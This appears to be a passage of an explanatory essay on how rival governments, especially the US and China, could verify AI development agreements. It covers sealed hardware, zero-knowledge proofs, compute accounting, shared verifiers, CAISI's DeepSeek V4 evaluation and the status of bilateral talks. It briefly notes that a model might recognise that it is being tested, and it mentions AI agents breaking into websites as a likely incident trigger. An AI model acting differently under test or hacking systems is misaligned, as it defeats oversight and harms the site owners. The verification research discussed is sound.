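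Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it no longer had banned weapons. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspecting them would have shown how he guarded himself, at a time when the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had reportedly placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

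They also argue that intrusive enough inspections would have satisfied the US government, and point out that the American-led survey searched Iraq thoroughly after the invasion. But that survey worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so it is weak evidence that any inspection could have satisfied the US government while Saddam was in power.

States can agree on arms limits more easily when they can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships because these took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspecting factories and bases might have solved this, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were.

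The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can help. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. A sensor at a Soviet missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles made there. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can also make arms control possible.

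A large data centre, like a warship, is hard to hide, so a rival could probably use satellite images to check a promise not to build one. But chips, like aircraft, have both permitted and forbidden uses. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and nobody can tell from a photograph which they are doing. An inspector with enough access to find out might also learn the training methods that give a developer its lead. Anthropic gave much the same reason for redacting METR's report, and it would have more reason to worry if the inspector worked for a competitor.

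### Tests in sealed hardware

A computer can play the part of the sensor at the missile factory by running a test and releasing only the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. It works in three steps:

- The developer and the auditor each check that the sealed area is running the agreed software. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in its questions and scoring code, all encrypted, so neither sees the other's material.
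- The computer runs the test inside the sealed area. Using a secret key built into the hardware, it signs a record of the score together with *hashes* of the model, questions and code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The record goes into a public log.
- A customer can later query the model in another sealed area and get a signed reply, which proves that the answer came from a model with the same hash.

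If the hardware is sound, this proves that a specific model got a specific score on a specific test. It also stops a developer from testing one version and selling another.

The prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's cloud. Processing 100,000 tokens in the sealed area cost $5.80, about 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same kind of processor without a sealed area, and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for such models. (The paper gives 21.7 times for the GPU comparison, but going by its prices, that is the ratio for the processor without the sealed area.) Schnabl and colleagues think a version built on GPUs with sealed areas might reduce the overhead to about 5 times, but they have not built one.

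Compression also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge, from 59% for the full model on a GPU to 51% for the compressed model. The system can prove that a compressed model was made from a particular full one, but not that the two behave alike.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. A Chinese government agency might not trust Amazon, just as an American one might not trust a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware and letting each reader decide which result to believe. This makes leaks more likely, because a single compromised system can expose the model and the questions. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, leaving no result to trust, is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is, which is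 enough for a leak, is about 14%. The trade-off between transparency and security remains, though it is milder than with human inspectors.

A signed score can't show whether the questions were hard enough or whether the model recognised the test. It also proves nothing about other models. A developer that had promised to stop training could submit its old model for testing every week while it trained a new one elsewhere.

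### Proofs without trusted hardware

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with secret weights produced particular answers to a test. The developer translates the model's calculations into a form the proof system can handle, runs the test, and generates a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights. Anyone can check the proofs on their own computer and can later ask the developer to prove that an answer it gave a customer came from the same weights.

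Generating a proof takes far longer than checking it. For a language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to generate and 2.7 seconds to check. It also needed a 219-gigabyte file. Each token a language model writes needs a separate proof, though computers can work on many proofs at once.

The time grows roughly in proportion to the number of calculations. A model the size of the one Schnabl and colleagues tested has 32,000 times as many parameters, so one token might take almost three years on similar equipment. This is only a rough estimate. South and colleagues designed their tool to handle almost any kind of model, and one designed for language models should be faster. They say their system is not yet suitable for frontier models.

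One proposal is to save work by proving only some answers, after the customer has received them. Suppose a developer secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of 10,000 answers. A customer who demands proof of 100 answers chosen at random has a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution. The developer generates 100 proofs instead of 10,000, but it must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the customer will pick.

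Like sealed hardware, these proofs cannot show that the developer has no other model.

### Accounting for computing power

A rival needs to know what a developer's chips are doing to verify a promise not to train a model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of claims that such checks might cover: that certain chips only answer queries and don't train models, that they run only a model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in demand for it.

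One tool is a *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic passing between servers. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange much more data than answering queries does, so the amount of traffic is evidence of what the chips are being used for. Another tool is *recomputation*, in which the verifier picks entries at random from the developer's log, repeats the work on equipment it trusts, and compares the results. If 2% of the entries are false, a sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. Power meters and procedures that prove a chip's memory has been wiped could make cheating harder.

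Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification tools on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement deserves more trust than a seller's demonstration. Neither project has shown that its tools work across a whole data centre, and Amodo gives no cost figures.

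Even perfect equipment covers only the chips it is attached to. If foreign governments can only roughly estimate how many chips a country has, that country could leave some out of its declaration without them noticing. South Africa's uranium accounts had the same kind of gap.

Counting chips is especially difficult between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China is trying to build its own chips, and that on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. American export records would not include chips made in China, and inspectors in China would not find chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. China has an extra reason not to provide a full list, because the list might reveal how Chinese companies had got around American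 controls.

### Which checks are ready

| Check | What it can prove | What people have shown so far | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a model whose weights are public | What that model can do | Governments and others already do it | Unreleased models; how the developer trained the model |
| Test in sealed hardware | An exact model got a given score on an exact test | A model with 8 billion parameters, at 48 times the GPU price | Weak questions; flaws in the hardware; other models |
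| Cryptographic proof | The same, without trusting a chip maker | A model with 250,000 parameters, at 46 minutes a proof | Weak questions; other models |
| Recomputing logged work | Declared chips did the work in the log | Pilots on a few racks | Undeclared chips |

A government can use the first check today without anyone's agreement. Sealed hardware is the closest of the others to practical use, because the remaining work is mostly engineering. Cryptographic proofs for the largest models need much faster methods. Computing accounts face both technical and political obstacles, since each country would have to let devices that its rival trusts into its most valuable data centres. Brundage and colleagues hoped to reach their highest assurance level for a single company by late 2027, and an agreement between hostile governments would probably take longer.

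The most developed checks are for promises about one identified model. The tools are weakest for promises to slow down or stop training, which depend on what a developer does with all its chips. Amodo therefore wants to combine these tools with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. An employee can report a data centre that no network tap covers, and a satellite may spot an undeclared one.

### Verifiers that both sides choose

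Rivals could also appoint a verifier together. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off they describe, because it could look at everything and reveal only whether the host had complied. The doubting side would have to trust it to report cheating, and the host would have to trust it not to leak what it saw or let in the other side's spies. The UN inspections in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

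Mutual approval does not guarantee a good verifier. If each side can veto candidates, a host that plans to cheat will veto the most thorough ones, and the two sides may settle on someone chosen mainly for an uncontroversial record. Publishing the shortlist and the vetoes would make this harder, because outsiders could see who had rejected a verifier with a strong record.

Alternatively, each side could appoint its own verifier, and both verifiers could examine the same evidence. Each government then hears from someone it trusts, but the host has to admit a person its rival chose. That is more acceptable if the visitor sees only a narrow result. For example, the two governments could agree on a test, inspect the software together and run it in sealed hardware. The rival's verifier would then learn the score but not the model's weights.

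The equipment could still be rigged. One precaution is to build ten identical devices and let the doubting side choose one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the host had tampered with one device, there would be a 90% chance that it was among the nine. If the host had tampered with more than one, at least one would be among the nine, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

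### Testing a rival's model without asking

A government does not need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 models with public weights. On 1 May the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, published its own evaluation of V4 Pro. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

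CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from standardised exams that accounts for which questions each model solves. According to a Russian news report on the evaluation, *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), V4 Pro scored about 800, plus or minus 28. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but they could depend on the choice of tests.

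According to the same report, critics objected to that choice because two of the nine benchmarks are private, so nobody else can reproduce the overall result, and the gap was largest on those two. On one cybersecurity test, V4 Pro scored about 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 Pro scored 90%, one point behind Opus 4.6.

CAISI had a good reason to use private questions, since a model trained on public ones would do worse on them. But DeepSeek's model would also do worse if CAISI had picked private tests that happened to suit American models, and outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without seeing the questions. CAISI could publish a hash of the questions before testing a model, then release the questions once it stops using them. Outsiders could then check that CAISI had not changed the questions to get the result it wanted.

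Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, which says V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". A company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so the lag was probably at least three months. If CAISI was biased towards American developers, its eight-month estimate may be too high. But an American agency could also have reasons to play up a Chinese threat, so its bias is harder to guess.

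The Decoder says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and disputes its claim that the gap is widening, because an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. Both sides therefore agreed that V4 Pro was behind, but not on how far behind it was or whether the gap was growing. Later results do not settle this. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark by October, compared with about 9% in May. Nobody can convert a gap in scores on one public test directly into months.

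Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the safety risks of a later version of the model, but not how far it trails American models. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a payment agreed in advance that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

An American official may doubt a report that DeepSeek paid for, and a Chinese official may doubt one from the US government. Public weights reduce this problem because either side can repeat any test whose questions are public. But these tests show only what the released model can do. CAISI could not tell from V4 Pro whether DeepSeek had a stronger unreleased model, or whether it had kept a promise about how it trained V4 Pro.

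### Where the US–China talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not announced any way to verify each other's restraint. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help each country interpret the other's test results, though neither would have to let the other run a test.

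The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own side's accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to alert each other. A likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. On 17 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

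A lack of alerts on such a channel is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. But a government can sometimes check the other's honesty, because it may notice an attack on its own computers before any alert arrives. If China independently traced ten break-ins to American AI agents and the United States had reported seven of them, China could estimate that the United States reports about 70% of such incidents. That estimate would probably be too high for accidents inside American laboratories, which China has little chance of noticing.

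Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control.

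The military promise would be very hard to verify. In Bessent's words, it covers any "major military operation", and the two sides could disagree about what counts as major. To check that a person had made the decision, a rival would need to see how orders pass through the other country's command systems, which are among the last things either military would reveal. This makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off about as severe as it could be.

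An agreement to slow AI development also looks distant. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting ended without a major breakthrough, days after the new American chip restrictions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, each government may expect to gain more from racing than from mutual restraint, and better verification alone would not change its choice.
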